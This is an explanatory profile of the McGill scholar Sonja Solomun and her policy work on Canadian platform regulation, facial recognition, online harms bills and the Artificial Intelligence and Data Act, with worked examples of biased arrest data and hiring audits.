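# Sonja Solomun: career, research and policy work on platforms and AI

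## Training, posts and the McGill centre

Sonja Solomun is a communications scholar at McGill University in Montreal. She works on the regulation of online platforms and artificial intelligence, and on the environmental damage both can do. She is an assistant professor (research) at the university's Max Bell School of Public Policy, where she also helped lead the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy from its launch.

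Canadians who follow the country's AI debate are most likely to have seen Solomun's name on a policy submission. She was among the researchers who published detailed criticism of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act of 2022, the federal government's first attempt at a general AI law, which never passed. She and her co-authors had already called for limits on facial recognition, software that identifies or verifies people by measuring their faces. Her focus on climate sets her apart from most people in that debate. In a Carleton University seminar announced as *The Political Economy of AI*, she set out to argue that "tech governance is climate action", linking data centres' energy and water use to the online spread of false claims about climate policy.

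The Max Bell School of Public Policy, in *Sonja Solomun Named a 2025 Bishop's University Top 10 After 10 Award* (2025), credits her with helping shape federal policy on platforms and AI. But the School was writing about its own employee and named no specific law or clause that she had changed, so it is hard to say how much influence she has had.

### Doctoral research

Solomun earned an honours degree in sociology, with minors in English and psychology, from Bishop's University in Quebec in 2009. She then completed an MA at Queen's University in Ontario and began a doctorate in communication studies at McGill. Her contributor page at Tech Policy Press, *Sonja Solomun*, lists her dissertation topic as platform governance and climate justice. She seems to have taken up climate justice later, since an early biography from Data & Society, a research institute in New York, describes her as working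 on "the histories and politics of platforms" and platform governance, and "most recently" on climate justice and AI.

Platform governance covers both the rules that online platforms set for their users and the laws and public pressure that constrain the platforms. Facebook governs its users when it deletes a post for breaking its rules, and is itself governed when a parliament requires it to explain its deletions or advertisers threaten to leave over them. Researchers study the two together because each shapes the other. A company may tighten its rules to prevent a law from being passed, and a law may in practice give the company more power to decide what people can say.

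Platform research is fairly young as a named field. Adams and Barrett report in *The Rise of Platforms* on a May 2019 meeting where scholars from several disciplines tried to document the role platforms had come to play in political, economic and social life. Solomun joined the effort to organise the field, and in March 2021 she published a proposed global research agenda for it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

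Communication studies is a broad field that includes this sort of work. Recent doctoral theses listed by McGill University deal with venture capital in American high technology, encrypted messages in the South African liberation struggle, and the design of touchscreens for making music. Older ones cover the renewal of Canadian radio licences and the history of machine translation. Another thesis on the list is about professional wrestling. Their common subject is how a medium or technology took its present form and how it affects the people who live with it.

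A computer scientist would build the software that picks the next video a teenager sees, or measure how well it predicts what the teenager will click on. A lawyer would ask what duty the company owes the teenager and who could enforce it. Someone with Solomun's training is more likely to ask how the company came to make its money from attention, and who had no say in that. Such questions help show that a technical problem is also a political one, but they do not by themselves produce an error rate or a draft legal clause. That may be one reason she so often writes with people from other disciplines.

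It is unclear whether she has finished the doctorate. Her McGill University department profile, *Sonja Solomun*, still listed her as "currently completing her PhD" in May 2026, but that wording is probably old, since the profile leaves out her professorship. The department's list of past theses had no entry for her in August 2024, but it included only one doctoral thesis for that year and would not show a later one.

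The best recent evidence on whether Solomun finished her doctorate is the biography that Bishop's University published when it gave her an alumni award in 2025. It lists an "M.A." from Queen's but no degree from McGill, where it mentions only her "doctoral research". Bishop's did give the university and date of another 2025 winner's PhD. Solomun therefore probably did not hold the degree when the biography was written, although its statement that she "went on to complete graduate studies" at Queen's and McGill could mean that she did. No public record of the degree or a deposited thesis has been found since.

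### The Centre under Taylor Owen

The Max Bell School launched the Centre with Taylor Owen as director and Solomun as research director. Owen, who has a doctorate from Oxford, had been research director of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University and taught digital media and global affairs at the University of British Columbia. At McGill he holds the Beaverbrook Chair in Media, Ethics and Communications. The Centre was publishing by 2020, when Owen and others, including the McGill computer scientist Derek Ruths, issued two briefings on a moratorium on facial recognition.

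The centre's stated purpose was to understand how new technology and media affect policy and public life. Chris Ragan, then the School's director, told the McGill Reporter, the university's news service, that existing groups tended to study either technology or media, and that this one would study both. The research had three streams: technology governance, information ecosystems (how news and rumour reach people, and what they do with them), and media and journalism. Among the first projects were a commission on what to do about online hate speech in Canada and a programme to explain new technologies to policymakers.

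At the launch, Owen spoke of policies that would get the most benefit and the least harm out of new technology. Solomun emphasized the public's power to hold companies and governments to account, and said, "It's time to collectively reclaim the problems that technology was promised to solve."

By August 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy counted 144 publications and 372 media appearances. Some of the publications are empirical, such as a 2024 study of what happened to Canadian news in the year after Meta blocked it on Facebook and Instagram, and reports on the information that circulated during federal and provincial elections. Others are policy advice to government. In 2026 Owen wrote a final report to the federal AI Strategy Task Force and, with his colleague Helen Hayes, argued that a revised online harms law should cover AI chatbots. The positions in these policy publications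 are those of the people who signed them. Solomun is named on at least a dozen items in the centre's catalogue, seven of them from 2021, and only two of those twelve are hers alone.

Solomun added a stream on the climate, which none of the three original streams had covered. The Climate Social Science Network calls her the founding program lead of the Centre's work on "Climate Justice, AI and Technology" in its scholar profile *Sonja Solomun*. In 2021 the Centre published essays in this area by outside writers, on subjects ranging from the environmental harm of making computer chips to the oil and gas groups that oppose Canadian climate policy. Since then, Solomun's own research has dealt with environmental justice, climate disinformation and, lately, AI agents.

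Her title changed as the Centre grew. She was research director and a PhD candidate when Solomun, Polataiko and Hayes (2021) published *Platform Responsibility and Regulation in Canada* in the digest of the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology. By December 2022, when she and the researcher Christelle Tessono wrote about the federal AI bill for Tech Policy Press, she was deputy director of the Centre and an academic associate of the School. She received the professorship later, by October 2025. It is a research appointment, which at most universities means that the holder mainly does research and teaches less than an ordinary professor.

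### Appointments outside McGill

Solomun's biographies also list several outside affiliations, which show whom she works alongside. Their importance is easy to overrate because titles like "fellow" and "affiliate" can mean anything from a salaried post to a nominal connection, and it is rarely clear from the biographies which applies.

Solomun was an outside fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology from 2022 to 2024, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's profile *Sonja Solomun*, though some later biographies still describe the fellowship as current. The Center for Democracy and Technology is a non-profit organisation in Washington that argues for civil liberties in technology law before Congress, regulators and the courts. Its outside fellows are mostly academics who keep their university jobs.

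Solomun is an affiliate of Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of data and automation. This means she is an outside researcher with a continuing tie to the institute, not a member of its staff. The institute's page on her, *Sonja Solomun*, lists one piece by her, a February 2021 blog post about building a network of researchers on platform governance.

Solomun is a founding member of the Platform Governance Research Network, which aims to bring together people who would otherwise publish in separate journals of law, communication and political science. Such organising matters in a field without departments of its own. She was also, for a time, an affiliate of a centre on technology and public life at the University of North Carolina, and in 2020 she co-founded the Coalition for Critical Technology, which campaigned against crime-prediction software.

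Solomun is also a research scholar with the Climate Social Science Network, at Brown University in Rhode Island. Its members are social scientists who study the politics of climate change, particularly the companies and lobby groups that have slowed action on it. The network clearly fits the other half of her work, on climate disinformation, because much of its research examines who funds doubt about climate change, while a specialist in platforms would start with how that doubt spreads.

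Solomun joined the Observatory on Information and Democracy in 2023 as its only Canadian representative. The Observatory is part of the Forum on Information and Democracy, which is led by civil-society organisations, so she does not represent the Canadian government there. The Observatory gathers research on news media, platforms and AI into assessments that governments can use, somewhat as the UN's climate panel does for climate science. Its first large publication, *Information Ecosystems and Troubled Democracy* (2024), is a review of more than 200 pages covering news media, AI and data governance. Solomun's share of the work on it is not on record. In February 2026, CIPS (2026), a centre for international policy studies in Ottawa, still listed the affiliation in her biography for a public event.

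### The merger and her present post

On 1 October 2025 the Centre announced that it was merging with the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a group that measures how information and misinformation move through Canadian media. (It is unrelated to the Observatory on Information and Democracy.) Owen was already the Observatory's principal investigator, and the School had listed the Observatory among the Centre's projects when the Centre launched. The merged body kept the Centre's name, and Aengus Bridgman continued to direct the Observatory within it.

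The same announcement, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Welcoming Anna Jahn as Executive Director of the Newly Merged Centre* (2025), named Anna Jahn as the new executive director. She came from Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, where she had been senior director of public policy and inclusion and had set up a fellowship in AI policy. She was to lead the integration of the two groups and develop their research and policy work. She also became an associate professor of research at the School.

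Owen remained at the Centre, though his title varied between sources. The Centre called him founding director in its announcement, as did DeWolf (2026) in *The social media landscape looks grim*, a report in McGill's alumni magazine that November. In between, the School called him director when it announced its next senior recruit in *Ethan Zuckerman named McGill University's inaugural Eddie Goldenberg Research Chair of Canada*. Zuckerman, a media scholar who co-founded the international blogging community Global Voices, is to start in 2027 and will work at the Centre alongside Owen.

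The announcement of the merger did not mention Solomun. Three weeks later the School still called her deputy director, as did the Centre in *Centre Staff*, a staff list from the end of the month. Her byline gave the title again on 27 February 2026, on an article about AI agents and climate disinformation that she wrote with Chris Russill for Canada's National Observer. McGill publicised the article in *Sonja Solomun on the risks of autonomous AI and climate disinformation* (2026).

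By July 2026 the Centre's own profile of her listed only the professorship. This is unlikely to be outdated text, because her October 2025 entry opened with a sentence giving both posts, and the July profile has the same sentence without the second half. Most of the remaining text is identical. Data & Society and Bishop's both still listed her as deputy director in May 2026, but outside organisations are often slow to update such details. The Centre can be slow too, as its October 2025 staff list still described a book by Owen as due in 2021.

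Solomun may therefore have given up the deputy directorship in the first half of 2026, or the Centre may just have shortened her biography. No announcement of a departure or a successor has surfaced, and no public source connects the missing title with the merger or with Jahn's arrival.

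## 2020–2022: crime prediction, facial recognition and online harms

In early May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could tell from a photograph whether someone was a criminal, "with 80% accuracy and with no racial bias". VentureBeat reported that the university took the announcement down after harsh criticism and later reposted it unchanged. The researchers, one of them a former New York police officer, meant the software for law enforcement. Their paper was due to appear in a book series from Springer, a large academic publisher.

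In response, Solomun founded the Coalition for Critical Technology with NM Amadeo, Chelsea Barabas, Audrey Beard, Theo Dryer and Beth Semel. Beard, a computer scientist, described its origins in an interview that she and Solomun gave to Radical A.I.'s podcast *Resistance Against the Tech to Prison Pipeline*. Dryer had called on Twitter for an open letter, and other scholars and activists helped write it in a shared document. The Coalition published the letter on 23 June with more than 1,000 signatures, and it had 2,435 by the time of the interview.

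### The letter on crime prediction

The signatories thought the science was unsound, and the Coalition called it "Physiognomy 2.0", after the old practice of reading character from faces. But their main argument would hold even if the 80% figure were right. Researchers train such programs on examples of people labelled criminal or not, and they usually take the labels from arrest or conviction records. Solomun said in the interview that those records reflect whom police choose to arrest and how judges rule, so they are not a neutral measure of who has broken the law.

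In a hypothetical example of the problem, two groups each have 1,000 people, including 100 offenders. Police arrest 40 of the offenders in the first group and 20 in the second, perhaps because they patrol the first group's streets more often. A model trained on the arrests estimates the risk at 4% in the first group and 2% in the second, although the true rate is 10% in both.

The model would still look accurate when tested on the following year's arrests, as long as the police kept the same habits. More data of the same kind would not help, because a million people in each group would only make the 4% and 2% estimates more precise. If police then used the scores to decide where to patrol, they would catch more offenders in the first group and the gap would widen.

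An accuracy figure also means little unless readers know what it measures. In the illustration, police arrested only 60 of the 2,000 people, so a program that predicted no arrests would be right 97% of the time. Filter's *Abolitionist Scientists Challenge Crime Prediction Software Research* reported that the Harrisburg researchers had not published their software's design, which made their 80% figure hard to interpret.

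The illustration assumes that the two groups offend equally. In reality, nobody has a full count of offenders, so it is unclear how much of a gap in arrests comes from policing and how much from offending. This makes the bias hard to measure and a claim of "no racial bias" very hard to support.

Beard also argued in the interview that better data or fairness measures could not solve the problem, because the whole criminal justice system rests on racist ideas of criminality. A reader can accept the point about arrest data without accepting this much larger political claim.

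The Coalition demanded that Springer drop the paper and publicly explain why, condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and admit its own part in spreading such claims. It also demanded that all publishers refuse similar work in future. Solomun said the Coalition targeted publishing because a respectable publication makes the idea seem normal and so increases demand for the tools.

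Springer said on Twitter the same day that it would not publish the paper. Two days later, it told VentureBeat that it had never accepted the paper. It said the series editor had rejected it on 16 June, after peer review, and had told the researchers on 22 June. If so, the letter did not cause the rejection, though the outcry in May may have contributed to it. The founders said in the interview that Springer had not fully met any of the three demands.

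The third demand is the most open to objection on grounds of academic freedom, because it would rule out a line of research in advance instead of letting reviewers judge each paper. Supporters could reply that journals already reject work whose basic measurements are invalid. But someone would still have to decide which studies the rule covered, and a badly worded rule might also block researchers who build such models to expose their faults.

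Beard said that some senior people in academia and industry hesitated to sign, in some cases because they thought the claims might be valid under certain circumstances. Most of the pushback came from computer scientists. But at least one person who had done similar research publicly admitted to being wrong.

### Facial recognition and the Privacy Act

Unlike crime prediction, facial recognition has a right answer, because the person in a video either is or is not the person in a licence photo. The software can still get it wrong. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and two children after software wrongly matched his driver's licence photo to blurry footage of a watch thief. They held him for 30 hours.

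*Facing the Realities of Facial Recognition Technology* (Stevens and Solomun, 2021) opened with his case. Yuan Stevens, who trained in law, worked at the Cybersecure Policy Exchange, a policy group at what is now Toronto Metropolitan University. Stevens and Solomun wrote the report for a federal consultation on the Privacy Act, which governs how federal institutions handle personal information. They drew on a roundtable their organisations had held with 30 experts and officials the previous November.

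They found that the Act did not distinguish biometric information, meaning measurements of the body, from other personal information such as a mailing address. Police need a warrant under the Criminal Code to take a DNA sample, but no comparable rule protected faces, which a camera can record by the thousand without anyone noticing. Canadians had learned mostly from news reports that the military, the federal police (RCMP) and the intelligence service had used facial recognition.

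Stevens and Solomun also cited a 2019 US standards institute test of 189 facial recognition algorithms. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black or East Asian people than white people.

They made four recommendations:

1. Parliament should name biometric information, including facial information, in the Act.
2. Federal institutions should not collect, use or disclose faces to identify people unless they have given notice and have either consent or explicit permission in law. They should keep as little as possible, such as a mathematical template instead of a photograph, and store it encrypted and in Canada.
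3. The Act should include the government's existing rules on automated decisions, which require public notice, tests for bias, staff training and a human to make the final decision in serious cases. Institutions should also consult the public first, and any exceptions for police should be very narrow.
4. The government should impose a moratorium on automated facial recognition and the disclosure of facial information.

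Under the second recommendation, Parliament could still authorize police facial recognition by statute, as it already has for photographing people in custody and immigration applicants. Parliament would have to decide openly on a matter that the police had mostly decided for themselves.

The moratorium would end once the government had developed the new rules in consultation with the public and its own institutions, and researchers had done more work on how the technology affects different groups in Canada. Stevens and Solomun did not say how much research would be enough, so the government would presumably have decided.

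They were also inconsistent about what the moratorium would stop. Their summary covered only "new and expanded uses", which would have let the RCMP continue existing uses, while the full recommendation covered current uses too. They cited Canada's 1967 moratorium on most uses of the death penalty as a precedent. That moratorium led to abolition, so people who feared that a pause would turn into a ban could have cited it too.

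The proposal was also limited because the Privacy Act binds only federal institutions, and much of Canada's policing is provincial or municipal. Several of those forces had used Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs from the internet and sold police a tool to search them. The same month, the federal privacy commissioner and those of three provinces found that Clearview had broken the law in all four jurisdictions, according to *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* by the law firm Torkin Manes.

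In June 2021 the federal commissioner found that the RCMP had also broken the Privacy Act, by obtaining personal information that Clearview had collected illegally. The RCMP disputed the finding. That December a House of Commons committee voted unanimously to study facial recognition.

### The parliamentary study and the law since

In June 2022, Solomun, Stevens and research assistant Julia Bugiel sent the committee a submission from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Study on the Use and Impact of Facial Recognition Technology*. They repeated the four recommendations but now wanted rules for private companies and provincial bodies as well. They also asked for a permanent limit in federal privacy law on using algorithms to identify people by their faces.

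They distinguished software that checks a known person's identity, as a phone does when it unlocks, from software that searches a database to identify an unknown face. They wrote that police use of the second kind was especially contentious because of its scale and because the law was unclear on how police may build such databases.

They again proposed a moratorium, at least for federal institutions. While it was in place, an expert panel would work out the conditions for lifting it, and each institution using the technology would commission an assessment of the privacy risks. Tessono, who later wrote with Solomun about the federal AI bill, went further in her own brief to the committee and recommended banning law enforcement from using the technology.

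After hearing 33 witnesses, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics made 19 recommendations in *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2022). It supported a moratorium on facial recognition for federal police and Canadian industry, with an exception for anyone who had consulted the privacy commissioner or had a judge's authorization. Unlike the submission's moratorium, this one covered private companies, but it left out federal bodies other than the police, such as the border agency. The exception was also wide, since anyone could qualify by consulting the commissioner without getting the commissioner's approval.

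Other recommendations were close to what Solomun and her co-authors wanted. The committee asked for a law defining acceptable uses of facial recognition and a ban on taking Canadians' images from the internet to fill facial recognition databases. It also wanted federal institutions to ensure that anyone supplying them with personal information had acted lawfully, which would have settled the RCMP's dispute with the commissioner. But most witnesses had called for a moratorium, so its inclusion in the recommendations is weak evidence that any one submission influenced the committee.

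The government did not have to follow the committee's recommendations, and Parliament appears not to have passed a law specifically on police facial recognition since. Police use still seems to depend on general privacy law, the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and guidance from the privacy commissioners.

In February 2026, British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld an order against Clearview AI, although the company had left the Canadian market during the investigation (Energeticcity.ca, *Clearview AI loses B.C. appeal of findings over facial recognition privacy breaches*, 2026). Clearview must stop offering certain services in the province. It must also make its best efforts to stop collecting residents' facial data without consent and to delete what it has (Carters, *B.C. Court of Appeal Upholds Privacy Order Against Clearview AI*, 2026).

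Clearview has asked the Supreme Court of Canada for leave to bring a further appeal, and it filed its last written argument on 1 June 2026, according to the docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia*. A final loss for the company would still leave open what police may do with their own mugshots and another firm's software.

### Proposals on platforms

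Meanwhile, Solomun was working on the regulation of online speech. In early 2021 the federal government planned to make platforms remove hate speech, child pornography, incitement to violence or terrorism, and intimate images shared without consent. In their article for the Harvard digest, Solomun and colleagues considered how to draft such a law so that it protected lawful speech and due process. They took no position on whether the law was a good idea.

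They worried mainly that platforms would remove too much. A platform that can be fined for leaving up an illegal post but not for deleting a legal one will tend to delete anything doubtful. A German law had given platforms 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" content, with fines of up to €50 million, and critics said it left companies too much discretion and too little guidance.

The authors wanted Canada to define each category of illegal speech clearly and treat the categories differently. They argued that a complaint should be enough to remove an intimate image shared without consent, since such an image is easy to judge. Hate speech is harder to judge, and they thought courts might be better placed to rule on it, but they did not settle whether a judge should have to decide before it is removed.

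They also proposed requiring complainants to give proper grounds and letting users defend their posts through a "counter-notice". Under American copyright law, a platform restores a post 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice unless the complainant goes to court. They acknowledged research suggesting that people rarely use this right. Counter-notices alone would therefore probably not have prevented much over-removal.

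They wanted the law to require platforms to produce transparency reports that gave more than totals. A million deletions could mean that a company had enforced the law well or had silenced many people who had done nothing wrong. Researchers and regulators would need to know what kinds of speech the company had removed and in what context, with users' privacy protected.

The government's proposal, published that July, included a 24-hour deadline, proactive monitoring and, as a last resort, website blocking. In *The Federal Government's Proposal to Address Online Harms*, Solomun and Owen (2021) objected to all three but devoted most of their submission to children, whom the proposal had considered only in connection with sexual exploitation.

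They asked the government to put the best interests of the child, a principle of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, ahead of commercial interests. They also wanted separate legislation for children that would cover legal but harmful content on subjects such as self-harm and disordered eating. It would set strict rules for paid and sponsored images with altered faces or bodies, and require companies to label them. Their case for labels was weak because they cited figures on anorexia and suicide but no evidence that labels reduce either.

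Solomun and Owen made a stronger case for regulating design, meaning the way companies build their services. In the Harvard article, "design" had meant the drafting of the law. Solomun and Owen wanted companies to assess risks to children and test features before releasing them, because a dangerous post can reach millions of children before anyone reports it.

Their best evidence was Britain's age-appropriate design code. In the weeks before the code took effect, Instagram announced that it would stop adults from messaging children they did not know, and Google announced that it would stop targeting advertisements at under-18s. But such rules require services to identify which users are children, and the submission did not discuss how they would do so.

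### The bills that followed

The 2021 proposal never became law. A later attempt, Bill C-63, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, as the law firm Gowling WLG's *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada* notes. The government tried again on 10 June 2026 with *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), the Safe Social Media Act, which would create a Digital Safety Act and a commission to enforce it. The bill covers the same seven categories of harmful content as C-63, according to the law firm Blakes' *Canada’s Digital Safety Act*. It also covers AI chatbots.

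Much of the bill is closer than the 2021 proposal to what Solomun and her co-authors wanted. It requires platforms to block only sexual content that victimizes children and intimate content shared without consent. Platforms do not have to search proactively for harmful content. They must label synthetic content, submit safety plans to the commission, and include design features that protect children.

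The Government of Canada (2026) says the bill aims to make services accountable for the environments they "design and operate". Solomun and Owen made a similar case five years earlier, but they had borrowed from British and European laws, so the similarity does not show that they influenced the bill.

The bill does much less to meet the Harvard article's call for clarity. The University of Ottawa law professor Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, counted 50 key decisions that it leaves to the cabinet or the commission, including which platforms it covers and what the protective design features are. One MP had defended this in the October debate by saying that a bill which settled everything would run to 1,500 pages, according to Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*

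Opponents have objected to online harms laws on free-speech grounds since the first proposal. Finckenstein and Menzies (2022), in *Social media responsibility and free speech*, pointed out that the proposal's five categories of content were already illegal. They preferred giving large platforms duties of care and a responsibility to protect Charter freedoms.

Bill C-34 goes some way in that direction. It does not require platforms to delete hate speech, but they must address it in their safety plans and could face multimillion-dollar fines. Critics still fear that platforms would delete lawful posts to be safe. The media policy blogger howardalaw (2026) writes in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* that the Conservatives want to limit the definition of hate to the "intense and extreme" speech covered by criminal law. Taylor Owen answered them at committee by asking whether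 he had a Charter right to receive "amplified information". That is a fair question about recommendations, but it does not address the worry about deletion.

The digital rights group OpenMedia considers the bill a real improvement on the 2021 proposal. But Schuler explains in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that the group wants platforms to be required to assess how their safety measures affect privacy and expression. This requirement would give companies a reason to consider the lawful speech they remove, which was also the purpose of the Harvard article's reporting and counter-notice rules.

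The most disputed part of the bill would ban under-16s from having social media accounts, though the commission could exempt platforms it judged safe. Geist told MPs that the ban was unlikely to work and vulnerable to a Charter challenge, and noted that France's Constitutional Council had struck down the core of a similar law in August. Australia has had a ban in force for a year, and Schuler cited studies from there that found 70 to 85% of under-16s still on social media.

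Other groups disagree about whether the bill is too strict or too weak. LeBrun (2026), in *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users*, reported that advocates warned age checks could seriously harm vulnerable communities. Griffin (2026), in *‘Waiting too long’*, reported that young people were among those who wanted a stronger bill. In early December 2026, the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year.

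The age checks also raise the problem of facial data again, because many users would have to show identification or submit to a face scan. Geist told the committee that scans cannot reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old and are less accurate for some racialized groups. Stevens and Solomun had wanted federal institutions to keep facial information in Canada. Many age-checking companies are foreign, and Geist found nothing in the bill that would require them to keep it there.

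## 2022–2026: Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

On 16 June 2022, while MPs were still studying facial recognition, industry minister François-Philippe Champagne introduced Bill C-27. Most of the bill revived an earlier one on how companies handle personal information, but it also contained the new Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which surprised even people who worked on AI policy.

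### How AIDA would have worked

AIDA covered the private sector. According to the Library of Parliament's summary of the original bill, it applied to anyone who designed, developed or managed an AI system, or made one available, in the course of international or interprovincial trade. It did not apply to federal institutions or to anything under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies.

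Most of the duties concerned "high-impact" systems, which the bill did not define. Cabinet would have set the criteria later by regulation, and each company would have judged whether its own system met them. If it did, the company would have had to look for risks of harm or bias, reduce them and check that its measures worked. It would also have had to publish a plain-language description of the system and tell the minister about any material harm.

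The minister would have held the enforcement powers. He could have demanded records, ordered an audit at the company's expense and ordered the company to fix what the audit found. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, he could have ordered the company to stop using it. He could also have named a senior official as AI and Data Commissioner, who would have had only the powers he delegated, which could not include making regulations.

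A company that broke the main rules faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum rose to $25 million or 5% for more serious offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, if it then caused such harm. Individuals could go to prison for those offences. All these penalties required a criminal conviction, though cabinet could have added administrative penalties by regulation.

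### Consultation

In November 2022 Solomun and five co-authors published *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* (Tessono, Stevens and colleagues, 2022), a report setting out detailed demands on the bill. They did not write it on behalf of their institutions. A month later Solomun and Christelle Tessono, the report's lead author, condensed it into five criticisms for Tech Policy Press. In *How To Fix Canada's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (Solomun and Tessono, 2022), they called AIDA an encouraging first step but said it needed "significant rewriting".

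Their first objection was that the government had held no public consultation on the Act. They feared that a law drafted in private would overlook the people AI most often harms, and wanted the government to consult those communities as well as technical experts. The longer report added that the minister could decide whether to consult anyone on the regulations, which would contain most of the detail.

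The history of consultation supports them. The industry department held 30 roundtables on its wider digital policy in 2018, according to *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025), but that was four years before AI appeared in a federal bill. Officials apparently consulted the government's own AI advisory council about AIDA, but Tessono and her co-authors could find no public record of the council's advice.

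Champagne answered that officials had held more than 300 meetings on Bill C-27 with business leaders, academics and civil society (Hemmadi, 2023, *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*). All the meetings took place after he introduced the bill. Brandusescu and Sieber report that they were by invitation only and that just nine were with civil society.

### Audits and the commissioner

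Solomun and Tessono's most concrete criticism concerned audits. They distrusted auditors chosen and paid by the company they were auditing.

A company sells software that shortlists job applicants, and the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that it has broken the rules on bias. He orders an independent audit. The company picks an auditor with the qualifications that the regulations require, agrees on the work and pays the fee. The auditor then looks at 2,000 past applications:

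| Job | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 200 of 800 (25%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Clerical | 100 of 200 (50%) | 280 of 800 (35%) |
| Both | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

If the auditor compares only the totals, the software looks fair. A breakdown by job shows that women did worse in both jobs, and a careful auditor would then ask whether their qualifications explained the gap. An auditor could stop at the totals without being dishonest, and one who hopes to be hired again has a reason to do so.

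The company would then have sent the report to the minister, who could have ordered the company to address "anything referred to in the audit report". If the report did not mention the gap, he could not have used that power to make the company close it. He would have had to order another audit or use a different power, such as prosecution.

The six-author report cited an experiment on pollution audits in India by Esther Duflo and colleagues, who found that auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the factory. This is good evidence that auditors can be biased towards the companies that pay them. But the researchers also assigned auditors at random and had their readings checked, so the change in payment alone cannot explain the improvement. Auditing an algorithm is harder than auditing pollution because there is no agreed method against which to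 check the auditor's work.

Solomun and Tessono got one detail wrong when they wrote that the company could decide whether to audit itself or hire an outsider. Under the bill, the minister would have made that decision. They proposed that an independent body develop rules on who chose the auditor, who paid and what the audit covered.

They also wanted that body to enforce the act, because the act's proposed commissioner would have depended on a minister whose department promoted the AI industry. They suggested either the existing privacy commissioner or a new regulator. The longer report also recommended an independent tribunal to impose penalties and a commissioner who answered to Parliament.

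The tribunal was the less developed idea. In one version it would have set audit standards, recalled products and punished violations, which is a lot of power for a body that is also supposed to judge cases impartially. The report's model was the privacy tribunal proposed elsewhere in Bill C-27. Cabinet would have appointed that tribunal's members on the minister's recommendation, but they would have had fixed terms and protection from dismissal without cause.

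A senior official defended the government's design to Hemmadi. Not all regulators answer to Parliament, the official said, and this one needed to stay close to the department's work on a fast-changing technology. The official cited the competition commissioner, whom Tessono and colleagues had used as an example of independence. The comparison supports their argument better, because cabinet appoints the competition commissioner, who enforces the law directly, while AIDA's commissioner would have had only the powers the minister delegated.

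The government addressed some of the critics' concerns in amendments that the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent to the Commons industry committee that November. The merged text in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows that the commissioner could order audits or carry them out, enter business premises and test systems. The commissioner would have to refuse if the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds. The company would no longer pay when the commissioner did the audit, and the minister could order it to fix any violation, even one not mentioned in an audit report.

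These changes would have addressed much of the objection to audits, but the commissioner could still have told a company to audit itself or hire its own auditor. The minister also kept the power to order a system off the market.

### Government use and competing definitions

Solomun and Tessono were worried about AIDA's exemption for government because public bodies had already misused AI. They pointed to the RCMP's unlawful use of Clearview AI and to the defence department's purchase of two AI hiring services. They wanted the act to cover government institutions too.

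Their description of the exemption was too broad. They quoted it as covering anyone "responsible for federal or provincial departments or agencies", but left out the words that limited it to people named in regulations. The bill therefore did not automatically exempt provincial departments. It did exempt federal institutions such as the RCMP, so their main point was still correct.

The remedy was harder than they suggested. AIDA rested on Parliament's power over trade and commerce, which is an awkward basis for supervising governments. The six authors saw no constitutional reason to exempt federal institutions, and they were probably right, but they wanted the act to cover "all government institutions", and provinces would have had strong grounds to resist. A year later the Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data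 Act* (2023) acknowledged the act's private-sector scope and asked for legislation on government use. (The Dais is a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University.)

Bill C-27 also defined AI in two ways. Its privacy part covered any "automated decision system" that assisted or replaced human judgment. AIDA covered systems that processed data about human activities at least partly on their own, using machine learning, a neural network or "another technique". Software that made a kind of decision no human had ever made might therefore fall under AIDA but not the privacy law. Someone it harmed could then lose the privacy law's right to an explanation.

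The longer report also warned that companies would escape the Act by claiming to use a technique that was not on the list. That was less likely, because both lists ended with a catch-all. The report called for a single definition based on what a system produces, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The 2023 amendments gave AIDA a definition of that sort and dropped the list of techniques.

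Startup and corporate executives also complained to the government that leaving the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations created uncertainty that could stifle innovation. The amendments replaced the promised criteria with a list of uses, including some by employers, health-care providers, police and courts. The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy welcomed the change but worried that a list could miss important uses, such as those in immigration or financial services. They also wanted basic transparency rules for less risky systems, but conceded that too much reporting could burden small and medium-sized companies.

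### Human rights and banned uses

AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual. Tessono told Hemmadi that this definition could miss cases where an AI tool affected a whole community but nobody could show how it had hurt a particular person. In the hiring example, a woman rejected for an engineering job could not tell from her own rejection that the software favoured men.

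Solomun and Tessono went too far, however, in writing that the bill had no explicit provisions acknowledging AI's unequal effects on marginalized groups, and no outright prohibitions. The bill required companies to reduce biased output from high-impact systems, and defined bias by the grounds in the Canadian Human Rights Act, which include race, sex and disability. It also made it a crime to build AI with personal information known to have been obtained illegally. The longer report called such prohibitions "useful first steps".

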